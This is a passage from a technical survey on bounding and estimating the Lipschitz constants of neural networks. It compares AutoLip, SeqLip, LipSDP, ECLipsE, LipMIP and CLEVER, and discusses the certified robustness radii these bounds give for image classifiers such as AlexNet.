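The difficulty depends partly on the norm. If we measure an input change by the sum of the absolute changes to its entries, the Lipschitz constant is the largest entry of any gradient. This is easy to find for the network above, because we can maximise an entry by including every vector that increases it. Froese and colleagues show that this constant can be computed in polynomial time for a wider class of convex networks of any depth. For general two-layer networks, however, they prove that computing the constant is NP-hard in this norm and many others.

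Estimating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network is NP-hard, even if the estimate only has to be rough. Given a hard puzzle, one can build a three-layer network that outputs zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution. The network's Lipschitz constant is then positive exactly when a solution exists and zero otherwise, so an estimate correct to within any fixed factor would be enough to tell whether there is one.

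All these results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built only to encode hard problems. The Lipschitz constant of a particular trained network may be easier to find. But no efficient method can work for every network, so Scaman and Virmaux turned to upper bounds.

### AutoLip

Deep learning software represents a network as a computation graph, a list of simple operations that each use the results of earlier ones. Backpropagation runs backwards through the graph to compute a gradient at one particular input. AutoLip instead makes a single forward pass, without needing a specific input, and bounds how fast each intermediate result can change as the network's input changes.

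AutoLip gives the input a bound of 1. For each later operation, it multiplies the bound of each earlier result the operation uses by the maximum magnitude of the operation's derivative with respect to that result, then adds the products. This is the chain rule with each derivative replaced by its maximum magnitude.

Scaman and Virmaux illustrate the algorithm with a function that contains an adjustable number. If we set that number to 2, the function is

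f(x) = ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − 2 sin x|,

and AutoLip proceeds as follows.

| Operation | Largest derivatives | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| x | – | 1 |
| p = x/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| q = sin x | 1 | 1 |
| r = ln(1 + eᵖ) | 1 | 1/2 |
| s = p − 2q | 1 for p, 2 for q | 1/2 + 2 = 2.5 |
| t = \|s\| | 1 | 2.5 |
| f = r + t | 1 for each | 1/2 + 2.5 = 3 |

The true constant is also 3, because at large values of x where cos x = −1, all the derivatives are close to their maximum and have the same sign. AutoLip is less accurate when terms cancel. For x − x, it gives a bound of 2, although the result is always zero.

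A layer multiplies its weights W by its input x, and the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which could be arbitrarily large. AutoLip therefore first replaces everything that does not depend on the network's input with its fixed value. This leaves only the derivative with respect to x, which is W and has a finite norm. If both factors depend on the input, as in x times x, the bound is infinite.

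In a plain chain of layers, each operation uses only the result before it, so AutoLip just multiplies the layers' constants. For ReLU networks, this is the product bound that Szegedy and colleagues had used. AutoLip also handles networks with branches and skip connections, without requiring a new formula for each design.

The result also depends on using the right constant for each kind of layer. Scaman and Virmaux use 1 for the sigmoid activation instead of 1/4. The bound is still valid with the larger value, but for a ten-layer network with nine sigmoid layers, it would be 4⁹ (about 262,000) times larger than with 1/4.

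### The norm of a convolution

AutoLip requires the spectral norm of every linear layer. Power iteration can compute it, but the full matrix of a convolution is awkward to write out. The first layer of the digit classifiers in the 2018 paper has only 800 weights, excluding biases, but its matrix for 28 by 28 pixel images has 4,608 rows and 784 columns, or about 3.6 million entries.

Scaman and Virmaux found a way to run power iteration on the convolution itself without writing out its matrix. For a layer f(x) = Mx + b, define

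g(x) = ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) is half the squared length of Mx, and its gradient is MᵀMx. Power iteration needs only this product, which deep learning software can compute with a forward and a backward pass through the layer. Once power iteration has produced a unit vector v, the length of f(v) − f(0) is the estimate of the norm. The same approach can also find the next largest singular values in turn, which SeqLip uses.

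### Layers that do not line up

The absolute value function shows how the product bound can be too large in even the smallest network. We can write it with two ReLUs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. The second adds the two entries, which stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of √2. AutoLip therefore gives a bound of √2 × √2 = 2. The true constant is 1, since the slope of |x| is 1 or −1.

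The first matrix always produces a multiple of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction that the second matrix stretches most. If both ReLUs were on, the second matrix would cancel the output and the slope would be zero. With one ReLU on and the other off, the slope is 1 or −1, so no combination gives a slope of 2.

In deeper networks, a ReLU layer can sometimes bring the output of one matrix closer to the direction that the next matrix stretches most. But its ability to do this is limited because it can only keep coordinates or set them to zero.

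### SeqLip

SeqLip starts from the exact expression for the Jacobian. For three weight matrices, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value that

‖M₃D₂M₂D₁M₁‖

reaches at any input, where D₁ and D₂ record which ReLUs are on, as in Yoshida and Miyato's argument. It is hard to know which patterns actually occur, so SeqLip allows all of them. This can only increase the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound.

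There are usually too many combinations of patterns to search, so the next step separates the layers. The singular value decomposition writes the middle matrix as M₂ = U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ, where U₂ and V₂ contain the singular vectors and Σ₂ has the singular values on its diagonal. Taking the square root of Σ₂ lets us cut the matrix in half:

M₃D₂M₂D₁M₁ = (M₃D₂U₂√Σ₂) × (√Σ₂V₂ᵀD₁M₁).

The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The left half contains only D₂ and the right half only D₁, so SeqLip can find the pattern that maximises each half's norm separately and multiply the two maxima. With K weight matrices, the product splits into K − 1 pieces, one for each activation layer.

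A ten-layer network with 20 units in each of its nine hidden layers has 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, combinations of patterns. SeqLip needs to check only 2²⁰ patterns for each hidden layer, about 9.4 million in all.

SeqLip never gives a larger bound than AutoLip on a ReLU network. Each inner matrix contributes the square root of its norm to two pieces, so even if every layer aligned perfectly, the product of the pieces would equal AutoLip's bound. The network for |x| has only one activation layer, so there is no inner matrix to split. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the states of the two ReLUs, SeqLip maximises |σ₁ − σ₂| over the four patterns and gets 1, the exact constant.

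In deeper networks the bound can still be too large, because the worst pattern for one layer may never occur together with the worst pattern for the next. SeqLip also multiplies the norms of the pieces, as if the pieces were perfectly aligned.

A layer with more than about 20 units has too many patterns to check one by one, so Scaman and Virmaux use Greedy SeqLip, which searches for the worst pattern by gradient ascent. For very large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Whenever they could compute the exact SeqLip value, the greedy search came within 1% of it. However, the search can miss the worst pattern, so Greedy SeqLip is not a guaranteed upper bound. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) makes this criticism of SeqLip in general.

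### The ideal gain of π per activation layer

How much smaller than AutoLip's bound can SeqLip's be? Scaman and Virmaux answer this for an idealised network in which each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest. The output of such a matrix points almost entirely along a single direction u, and the next matrix responds almost entirely to the part of its input along another direction v, where u and v both have length 1. With the ReLUs in between, the product of the two norms shrinks by the factor

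|σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + … + σ_nu_nv_n|,

where each σ is 0 or 1. The worst pattern keeps the units for which u and v have the same sign and turns off the others, or the reverse if that gives a larger total.

Suppose that u and v are random and the layer is wide. If every unit stayed on, the positive and negative products would nearly cancel. Turning off the units with negative products prevents this. The absolute values of the products add up to about 2/π, and the positive products account for half of that, so the factor is about 1/π, or 0.32. Each activation layer then reduces the bound by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so the total reduction is a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

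This is the typical improvement for random directions. Scaman and Virmaux call it the best one can hope for, but two vectors with no nonzero coordinates in common would reduce the factor to zero. They tested the prediction on artificial networks with 100 units per layer, random singular vectors and a largest singular value of 1. When the other singular values were small, SeqLip's bound closely followed the predicted decline as they added layers.

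The guaranteed reduction shrinks quickly as the ratio of the second singular value to the first grows. If the ratio is 0.1 in both matrices and the directions are random, the theorem behind the prediction guarantees a reduction by a factor of about 1.85 instead of 3.14. Above a ratio of about 0.41, it guarantees no reduction. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty tends to make the largest singular values nearly equal, so the theorem probably guarantees no reduction for networks trained with it. Luo and colleagues point out that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers in a real network are not independent, so there is no reason to expect a factor of π after training.

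### Results on trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux compared the bounds on AlexNet, on convolutional networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and on small networks with 20 units per layer, trained to fit a random smooth function of two variables from 15,000 points. For AlexNet and the MNIST networks, they used the greedy version of SeqLip.

| Network | Layers | AutoLip | SeqLip | Best lower estimate |
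|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Synthetic | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| Synthetic | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| Synthetic | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| MNIST | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | none given |

The synthetic networks are the most informative because they have only two inputs, so the Jacobian can be computed on a fine grid and its largest norm used to estimate the constant. This estimate is a lower bound, but it should be close to the true value. Between the four-layer and ten-layer networks, the grid search value less than tripled, from about 6.6 to 17, while AutoLip's bound grew hundreds of times larger, from 33 to 19,248. For the ten-layer network, AutoLip's bound is about 1,100 times the grid search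 value. SeqLip reduces the bound by a factor of 7.8, to 144 times the grid search value.

Replacing each spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives an even looser bound of 7.3 million for the ten-layer synthetic network.

SeqLip's improvement on AutoLip's bound falls well short of the ideal factor of π per activation layer. In all nine networks, the geometric mean reduction per activation layer is between about 1.15 and 1.31. For AlexNet, which has seven activation layers, the ideal would have reduced the bound by a factor of about 3,000, but SeqLip reduced it by a factor of 6.6.

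Grid search is impossible on images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Gradient ascent over the inputs doesn't work either, because the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece, so a small step doesn't change its norm. For the MNIST networks, Scaman and Virmaux used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. This produced the figure of 108 for the ten-layer network. The true constant is probably higher, since on the ten-layer synthetic network annealing found only 5.8 where the grid search found 17.1. The constant of the ten-layer MNIST network lies between 108 and 4.5 million, or below about 820,000 if the greedy search came close to the maximum it was searching for.

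### What the AlexNet bound certifies

Suppose AlexNet classifies a photograph with a margin of 10, about the same as the margin of the ordinary ResNet-56 described earlier. With AutoLip's bound, the certified radius is

r = 10 / (√2 × 36,200,000) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value in one pixel by one level out of 256 moves the image by about 0.004, which is 20,000 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers no change that an ordinary image file can store. Even if SeqLip's figure were a guaranteed bound, it would raise the radius only to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

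Real attacks on AlexNet need changes far larger than the certified radius. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* tested another trained copy of the network by moving images in the direction that the convolutional layers stretch most. It reports that the smallest changes that fooled the network had a length of around 1,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is about 4, roughly 20 million times the certified radius.

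### Whether the network or the method is to blame

AlexNet may really be that sensitive at some input, or the bound of 36 million may be far too large. Scaman and Virmaux suspected that the true constant was well below the bound, but they left the question open and gave no lower estimate for AlexNet. If the true constant were 100, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of 0.07, and a better estimation method would be enough to prove it. If it were close to 36 million, no method could certify anything useful from the global constant, and the network would have to change.

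The results for the synthetic networks suggest that most of the excess comes from the method. Tsuzuku and colleagues' rough estimate that the product bound was 40 times too large for a small convolutional network suggests the same. But these networks are much smaller than AlexNet.

The convolutional part of AlexNet, whose product bound is 2,510, provides more direct evidence. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* computes the spectral norm of the Jacobian at 500 photographs and finds a maximum of 1.44, about 1,700 times smaller than the bound. It argues that 1.44 is close to the true constant because 50 photographs from a single class gave a similar range of values. This argument is weak, since all the photographs were sampled at random, without a search for inputs where the network is unusually steep. The paper's estimates also depend heavily on the choice of inputs.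 The ratio of 0.0073 mentioned earlier, the largest over a million pairs of photographs, is about 200 times smaller than 1.44, because two different photographs are too far apart to reveal steep changes close to either one.

Virmaux and Scaman give two reasons for the gap between the product bound and the measured values. One is the misalignment that SeqLip is designed to account for. The other is that ReLU and max-pooling tend to bring two inputs closer together. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio between pairs of photographs from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier. AutoLip counts every ReLU as a factor of 1, so its bound does not reflect this effect.

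Even the true constant might certify too small a radius to be useful. If the bound for all of AlexNet is also about 1,700 times too large, which is only a guess, the true constant is around 21,000. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of about 0.0003, still less than a one-level change to a single pixel. The certified radius may therefore be small both because the bound is loose and because the network is sensitive. Tighter upper bounds would help to test this. Fazlyab and colleagues soon offered some in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that methods of this kind still scale much worse than multiplying norms.

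## Tighter estimates from semidefinite programs, exact solvers and local bounds

The product bound describes each layer by a single number, its largest stretch, and does not account for how the layers interact. The best-known method that uses more of this information is LipSDP, introduced by Fazlyab and colleagues in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Two of its three versions return guaranteed upper bounds, unlike Greedy SeqLip, but they take far more computation than multiplying norms. Much of the later work aims to reduce this computation. Other methods compute exact constants for small networks, or handle large ones by giving up the guarantee.

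### A slope limit on each neuron

LipSDP replaces each activation function with a limit on its slope. Suppose that a neuron's input changes by Δz, and that its output changes by Δa as a result. The slope limit is

α ≤ Δa/Δz ≤ β

for every possible change. For ReLU and tanh, α is 0 and β is 1, so the output never moves in the opposite direction to the input and never moves further. We can write this without a division as

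Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only the weaker fact that the vector of output changes is at most as long as the vector of input changes. That fact alone would allow two neurons whose inputs change by (1, −1) to have outputs that change by (1, 1), since both vectors have the same length. The slope limit rules this out, because the second neuron's output can't rise when its input falls.

### The matrix inequality for one hidden layer

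A network with one hidden layer has the form f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies the activation function to each neuron. When the network's input changes by Δx, the hidden neurons' inputs change by W₁Δx, their outputs change by some vector Δa, and the network's output changes by W₂Δa. The Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ if ‖W₂Δa‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for every Δx and Δa that the slope limits allow.

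LipSDP does this by adding the slope limits together. It multiplies the inequality for neuron i by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is a number of at least 0 that it can choose freely. If T is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the sum is 2ΔaᵀT(W₁Δx − Δa), which is never negative for changes that can really occur. Now suppose that

‖W₂Δa‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2ΔaᵀT(W₁Δx − Δa) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δa, whether or not they can occur. For those that can, the last term is at least 0, so the first two must add up to at most 0, which is what we wanted to show.

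The inequality holds for all vectors exactly when the matrix

M = [ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue. (The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.) The entries of M are linear in ρ and the λᵢ. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem whose global minimum a solver can find numerically. The bound on the constant is √ρ. With more hidden layers, M gains a row and a column of blocks for each one, but the argument stays the same.

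The absolute value function shows the gain over the product bound. The network for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. With ρ and both λᵢ set to 1, the left-hand side of the inequality simplifies to

−(Δx − Δa₁ + Δa₂)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of 1, the exact constant. It also never does worse than the product bound, because setting every λᵢ to ‖W₂‖² is enough to prove the product bound, and the solver looks for the best choice.

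### How close the bound comes

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, but LipSDP's error is limited for a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) show in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that its bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the longest gradient over all on/off patterns of the neurons. They also cite a proof that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard for essentially the same matrix problem, so a better general method is unlikely.

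LipSDP's bound can be too large because it covers all activation patterns, including some that no input produces. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The slope would be 2 if both ReLUs were on at once. No input turns both on, but the slope limits treat each neuron separately and don't rule out this combination, so LipSDP gives 2.

In the original experiments, on digit classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and CPLip, another method with guaranteed bounds. The LipSDP values were also close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. The researchers treated this norm as a lower bound on the true constant and concluded that LipSDP was nearly exact. But the norm describes the network with every neuron on, which may not happen for any input. For the function in the previous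 paragraph, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. The experiment does suggest that LipSDP comes close to the longest gradient over all activation patterns, but the true constants may be lower.

### The version that was wrong

The three versions of LipSDP differ in how many numbers the solver may choose. LipSDP-Layer uses one number, λ, for each layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a constraint for each pair of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate version. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that LipSDP-Network's estimates can fall below the true Lipschitz constant.

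The extra constraint requires Δa₁ − Δa₂ to lie between 0 and Δz₁ − Δz₂. This can fail even when both neurons have the same activation function, because they may start from different points on it. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0, and that of another rises from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The input changes differ by 0.5, but the output changes differ by −1, which is outside the range from 0 to 0.5. The original proof shifts the activation function so that every change starts from zero. After the shift, neurons that started from different points no longer have the same function, so the constraint on pairs fails.

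Pauli and colleagues also give a complete network for which the method breaks down:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2 this is close to a cosine, and its slope at x = −1 is about 0.93. In their version of the network, both neurons multiply x by the same weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The faulty constraint forces their outputs to change equally too. Since the network subtracts one output from the other, its output can never change under this constraint, and LipSDP-Network accepts any positive bound, however small. A certificate based on such a bound could cover any radius.

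The error doesn't affect the other two versions because they use only the limits on single neurons. Wang and colleagues also derive LipSDP-Neuron independently. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) note that the later, faster method Chordal-LipSDP has the same problem unless its parameter τ is zero.

### How the cost grows

On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took 8 minutes for 3,000 neurons. These networks are small for image classification. In the digit classifiers that Scaman and Virmaux tested, the first convolutional layer alone has 4,608 outputs.

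For n hidden layers of m neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani put the computational complexity of LipSDP at the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. Fazlyab and colleagues reduced the computation for deep networks by splitting them into blocks, bounding each block and multiplying the results. With blocks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron handled 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, and LipSDP-Layer in about 4. But multiplying the block bounds assumes, as the product bound does, that the two sides of each join line up perfectly.

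### Solving one layer at a time

Each layer connects only to its neighbours, so most of the blocks in the large matrix are zero. Xu and Sivaranjani use this structure to replace the matrix with a chain of small ones, one per layer, and show that the inequality for the large matrix holds exactly when the inequalities for all the small ones do. Their algorithm, ECLipsE, starts at the input and chooses each layer's λs by solving a small semidefinite program that also takes the next weight matrix into account. Choosing the λs one layer at a time can loosen the bound, because the best choice for the next layer may be a poor one for the layers after it.

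A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite program. It starts with M₀ = I, and for each hidden layer k it computes

F_k = W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ, λ_k = 2/‖F_k‖ and M_k = λ_kI − (λ_k²/4)F_k.

For the last layer K, ECLipsE-Fast computes only F_K, and the bound is √‖F_K‖. On the network for |x|, this gives λ = 1 and a bound of √2, the geometric mean of the product bound of 2 and the true constant of 1. The full ECLipsE accounts for W₂, so it uses λ = 2 and gets a bound of 1. A short calculation shows that ECLipsE-Fast can't exceed the product bound either.

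The computation grows as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast, where n is the number of layers and m the number of neurons per layer, so both scale linearly with depth. With 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while both versions of ECLipsE still produced bounds. In the largest test, ECLipsE-Fast bounded a network of 50 layers with 1,000 neurons each in 15.6 seconds. The full ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 neurons.

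The deep networks in these tests had random weights. A method of this kind can improve most on the product bound when layers are not aligned. Random layers rarely are, but training may align them. The trained networks had only three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, and all the methods gave very similar bounds for them. ECLipsE also covers only fully connected networks, so a convolution must first be written out as a full matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) also works layer by layer, but handles convolutional and pooling layers directly.

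LipDiff, another 2024 attempt to scale up, reformulates the semidefinite program to run in ordinary deep learning software, but its bounds can be too loose to be useful, even if they are valid. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on two large graphics processors, it returned values 10 to 100 times the product bound on moderately sized networks, and 10,000 to a million times the product bound on 50-layer networks.

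### Polynomial optimisation and the max norm

LipSDP measures perturbations by their Euclidean length. Converting its bound to the max norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for a 784-pixel digit. Working in the max norm from the start is usually better. For a single class score, the constant is then the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

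LiPopt, the method in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, treats the state σ of each neuron as an unknown between 0 and 1. The gradient is then a polynomial in these unknowns, and LiPopt looks for the smallest number that the polynomial provably can't exceed. For |x|, the slope is σ₁ − σ₂, and

1 − (σ₁ − σ₂) = (1 − σ₁) + σ₂.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the slope can't exceed 1. In larger networks, LiPopt uses linear programming to search for a similar identity, built from products of terms such as σ and 1 − σ. The products must have at least as many factors as the network has layers, and the number of possible products quickly becomes unmanageable. Wang and colleagues estimated that using products of three factors would take at least 200 hours on a network with just eight hidden units, so they could run LiPopt only on two-layer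 networks.

They compared it with their own method, GeoLIP, which is essentially LipSDP-Neuron rewritten for the max norm. The networks were fully connected digit classifiers, and each figure is for a single class score. The second column gives the largest value found at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true constant.

| Network | Largest sampled value | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product bound |
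|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 175 | 185 | 259 | 579 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 307 | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 1,131 | 8,327 | too slow | 82.4 million |

For the smallest network, Wang and colleagues could also check every activation pattern of the 16 hidden units, which took 4.8 seconds. The maximum was 175.24, the same as the largest sampled value. The maximum over all patterns can't be below the true constant and a sampled value can't be above it, so 175.24 is exact, and GeoLIP's bound was 6% too high. On this network, GeoLIP took 28 seconds and LiPopt took 26 minutes. On the network with 256 hidden units, GeoLIP took 16 minutes and LiPopt took 45, although the two programs used different solvers in both cases.

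The eight-layer network adds to the evidence that product bounds are enormous mainly because of how they are calculated, not because of the network. GeoLIP lowered the bound by a factor of about 9,900 in five and a half minutes. Its bound is still 7.4 times the largest sampled value, and the true constant could be anywhere between the two.

### Local bounds

Near a given input, many neurons can't switch on or off. If x is between 4 and 6, ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(−x) is always off, so their difference has a slope of exactly 1. LipSDP's bound of 2 was too large only because it covered activation patterns that can't occur, and restricting the input removes some of them. For a ReLU that can't switch, the slope range shrinks from between 0 and 1 to exactly 1 or exactly 0. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the layer-by-layer method to local bounds and includes a proof that narrower slope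 ranges never lead to a larger bound.

We can use bounds on the earlier layers to find out which neurons can't switch. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 at the centre of the neighbourhood, and the layers before it magnify a change by a factor of at most 10. Then for any perturbation of length up to 0.2, the neuron's input stays between 1 and 5, so the neuron stays on.

A local bound L holds only within a distance R of the input, so the certified radius is the smaller of M/(√2·L) and R, where M is again the margin. A larger R allows a larger radius but usually also makes L larger. In the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the local constant seemed to be only slightly smaller than the global one, so a local bound may help mostly because it is easier to make tight.

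Jordan and Dimakis went further and computed the local constant exactly, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). Their method, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that might switch gets an unknown s that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output a has to satisfy

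a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 these conditions force a to equal z, and with s = 0 they force a to be 0. The gradient depends on the same unknowns, so the program excludes patterns that no input in the neighbourhood can produce. This can fail when an input puts several ReLUs exactly at their kinks, because the conditions then allow both values of s for each of them. For example, both ReLUs in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) receive 0 when x is 0, so if the neighbourhood includes 0, the program can count both as on and return 2 instead of 1. For almost all weights and biases, the result is exact.

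LipMIP's solver tries both values of each s, and abandons a branch once it can show that nothing in it beats the best gradient found so far. In the worst case it must search almost all the branches, so the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons that might switch. Wang and colleagues' exhaustive search, a cruder exact method, took seconds with 16 hidden units and would have taken more than 20 hours with 256.

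### Sampling gradients with CLEVER

A network too large for any of these methods still has gradients that we can compute at one input at a time. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), uses them to estimate a local constant. It works with the difference between the score of the predicted class and the score of a rival:

1. Choose a ball around the image, and draw many batches of random points inside it.
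2. Compute the length of the gradient at every point, and record the largest in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme-value theory predicts this distribution, under certain conditions, for the maximum of many samples that have a finite upper limit.
4. Take the upper limit of the fitted distribution as the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the difference between the two scores by this constant. The result, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller, is the CLEVER score.

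The fit lets the estimate exceed the largest sampled gradient, and the method works on large image classifiers because it needs only gradients. But the score only estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example and does not prove a lower bound on it. As Fazlyab and colleagues note, the sampled gradients do not guarantee an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The estimate can be far too low if the sample misses a small region where the gradient is large. Suppose the gradient has a length of 1 almost everywhere in the ball, and 100 in a region that fills a millionth of the volume. A sample of 100,000 points would miss that region about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 1, which is 100 times too low. Random points also cover the ball poorly when there are many inputs. For a 784-pixel image, the inner half of the ball's radius contains about one part in 10²³⁶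 of its volume, so points drawn uniformly will in practice never land there, although that is where the smallest adversarial perturbations would be.

Ian Goodfellow raised a related objection to CLEVER in 2018. He argued that it would greatly overestimate the robustness of networks that hide their gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest of 256 levels. Stored images already use these levels, so the rounding changes none of its predictions on them, and an attacker can fool it with the same altered images that worked without rounding. But its output is now constant except at jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER gives the classifier its highest possible score.

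The theory behind CLEVER doesn't apply to a staircase, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. But the method still fails if we replace each jump with an extremely steep ramp, which makes the constant finite, because random points almost never land on a ramp. An upper bound from LipSDP or a similar method would still be correct for such a network, though far too large to be useful.

### What each method returns

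The table gives the largest networks in the tests described here, but the methods may also work on larger ones. In the cost column, n is the number of hidden layers and m is the number of neurons in each.

| Method | Returns | Scope | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Upper bound | Global | One norm per layer | Any network built from layers with known constants |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Upper bound | Global | About n⁴m⁴ | 3,000 neurons in one layer, or 50,000 in blocks, in 12 minutes |
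| LipSDP-Layer | Upper bound | Global | Lower than LipSDP-Neuron | The same networks in 8 and 4 minutes |
| LipSDP-Network | No valid bound | Global | One unknown per pair of neurons | Small networks only |
| GeoLIP | Upper bound (max norm) | Global | One large semidefinite program | 8 layers with 64 units per hidden layer in 5.5 minutes |
| LiPopt | Upper bound (max norm) | Global or local | Grows very fast with depth | 2 layers, 256 hidden units in 45 minutes |
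| ECLipsE | Upper bound | Global | About nm⁴ | 50 layers of fewer than 300 neurons |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Upper bound | Global | About nm³ | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 16 seconds |
| *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* | Upper bound | Local | Works layer by layer | Deep feedforward networks |
| LipMIP | Exact value for almost all weights | Local | Exponential in the worst case | Small ReLU networks |
| CLEVER | Estimate | Local | Many gradient computations per image | Large image classifiers |

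None of these tests includes a network as large as AlexNet, so they do not show how far AlexNet's constant lies below the product bound. Brau and colleagues also point out that a better estimate alone does not make a certificate large, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the images.

Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, note that existing bounds weaken substantially as networks get deeper. They study models that behave like infinitely deep networks, for which multiplying layer by layer can't give a useful bound. For one class of these models, they derive a bound from a single design parameter, so no solver is needed after training.

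## Image classifiers built with a known Lipschitz constant

Designers can build a network so that the plain product bound is small and close to the true Lipschitz constant, then train it for large margins, instead of estimating the constant of a finished network. In the comparison by Brau and colleagues, the 1-Lipschitz network (constant at most 1) was built this way and certified a radius of about 0.24. The ResNet-56, which was not, lost its margin within about 0.07.

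### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues took a first step in this direction in 2018. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, leaves the layers as they are but puts the product bound into the loss. The user chooses a target radius c, and each training step then does the following:

1. Compute the class scores for a batch of images, as usual.
2. Estimate the product bound L with one round of power iteration per layer.
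3. Add √2·c·L to the score of every class except the correct one.
4. Apply the softmax and the usual classification loss to the altered scores.

The correct class still has the highest score after step 3 only if its margin is larger than √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius larger than c. L is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising the margin or lowering L. Scaling up the scores does not help, because L grows with the margin. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty lowers the norms without regard to the margin. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. If c is far too large, the network minimises the loss by giving every image the same scores.

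This training also tightens the bound. On the small digit classifier described earlier, the product bound fell from about 40 times the estimated true constant to 1.42 times.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with Carlini–Wagner, a strong iterative method. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations of increasing Euclidean length.

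| Length of perturbation | Lipschitz-margin training | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval network | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.38 | 98.27 | 98.30 | 98.31 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 73.66 | 71.35 | 72.38 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.35 | 17.92 | 20.98 |
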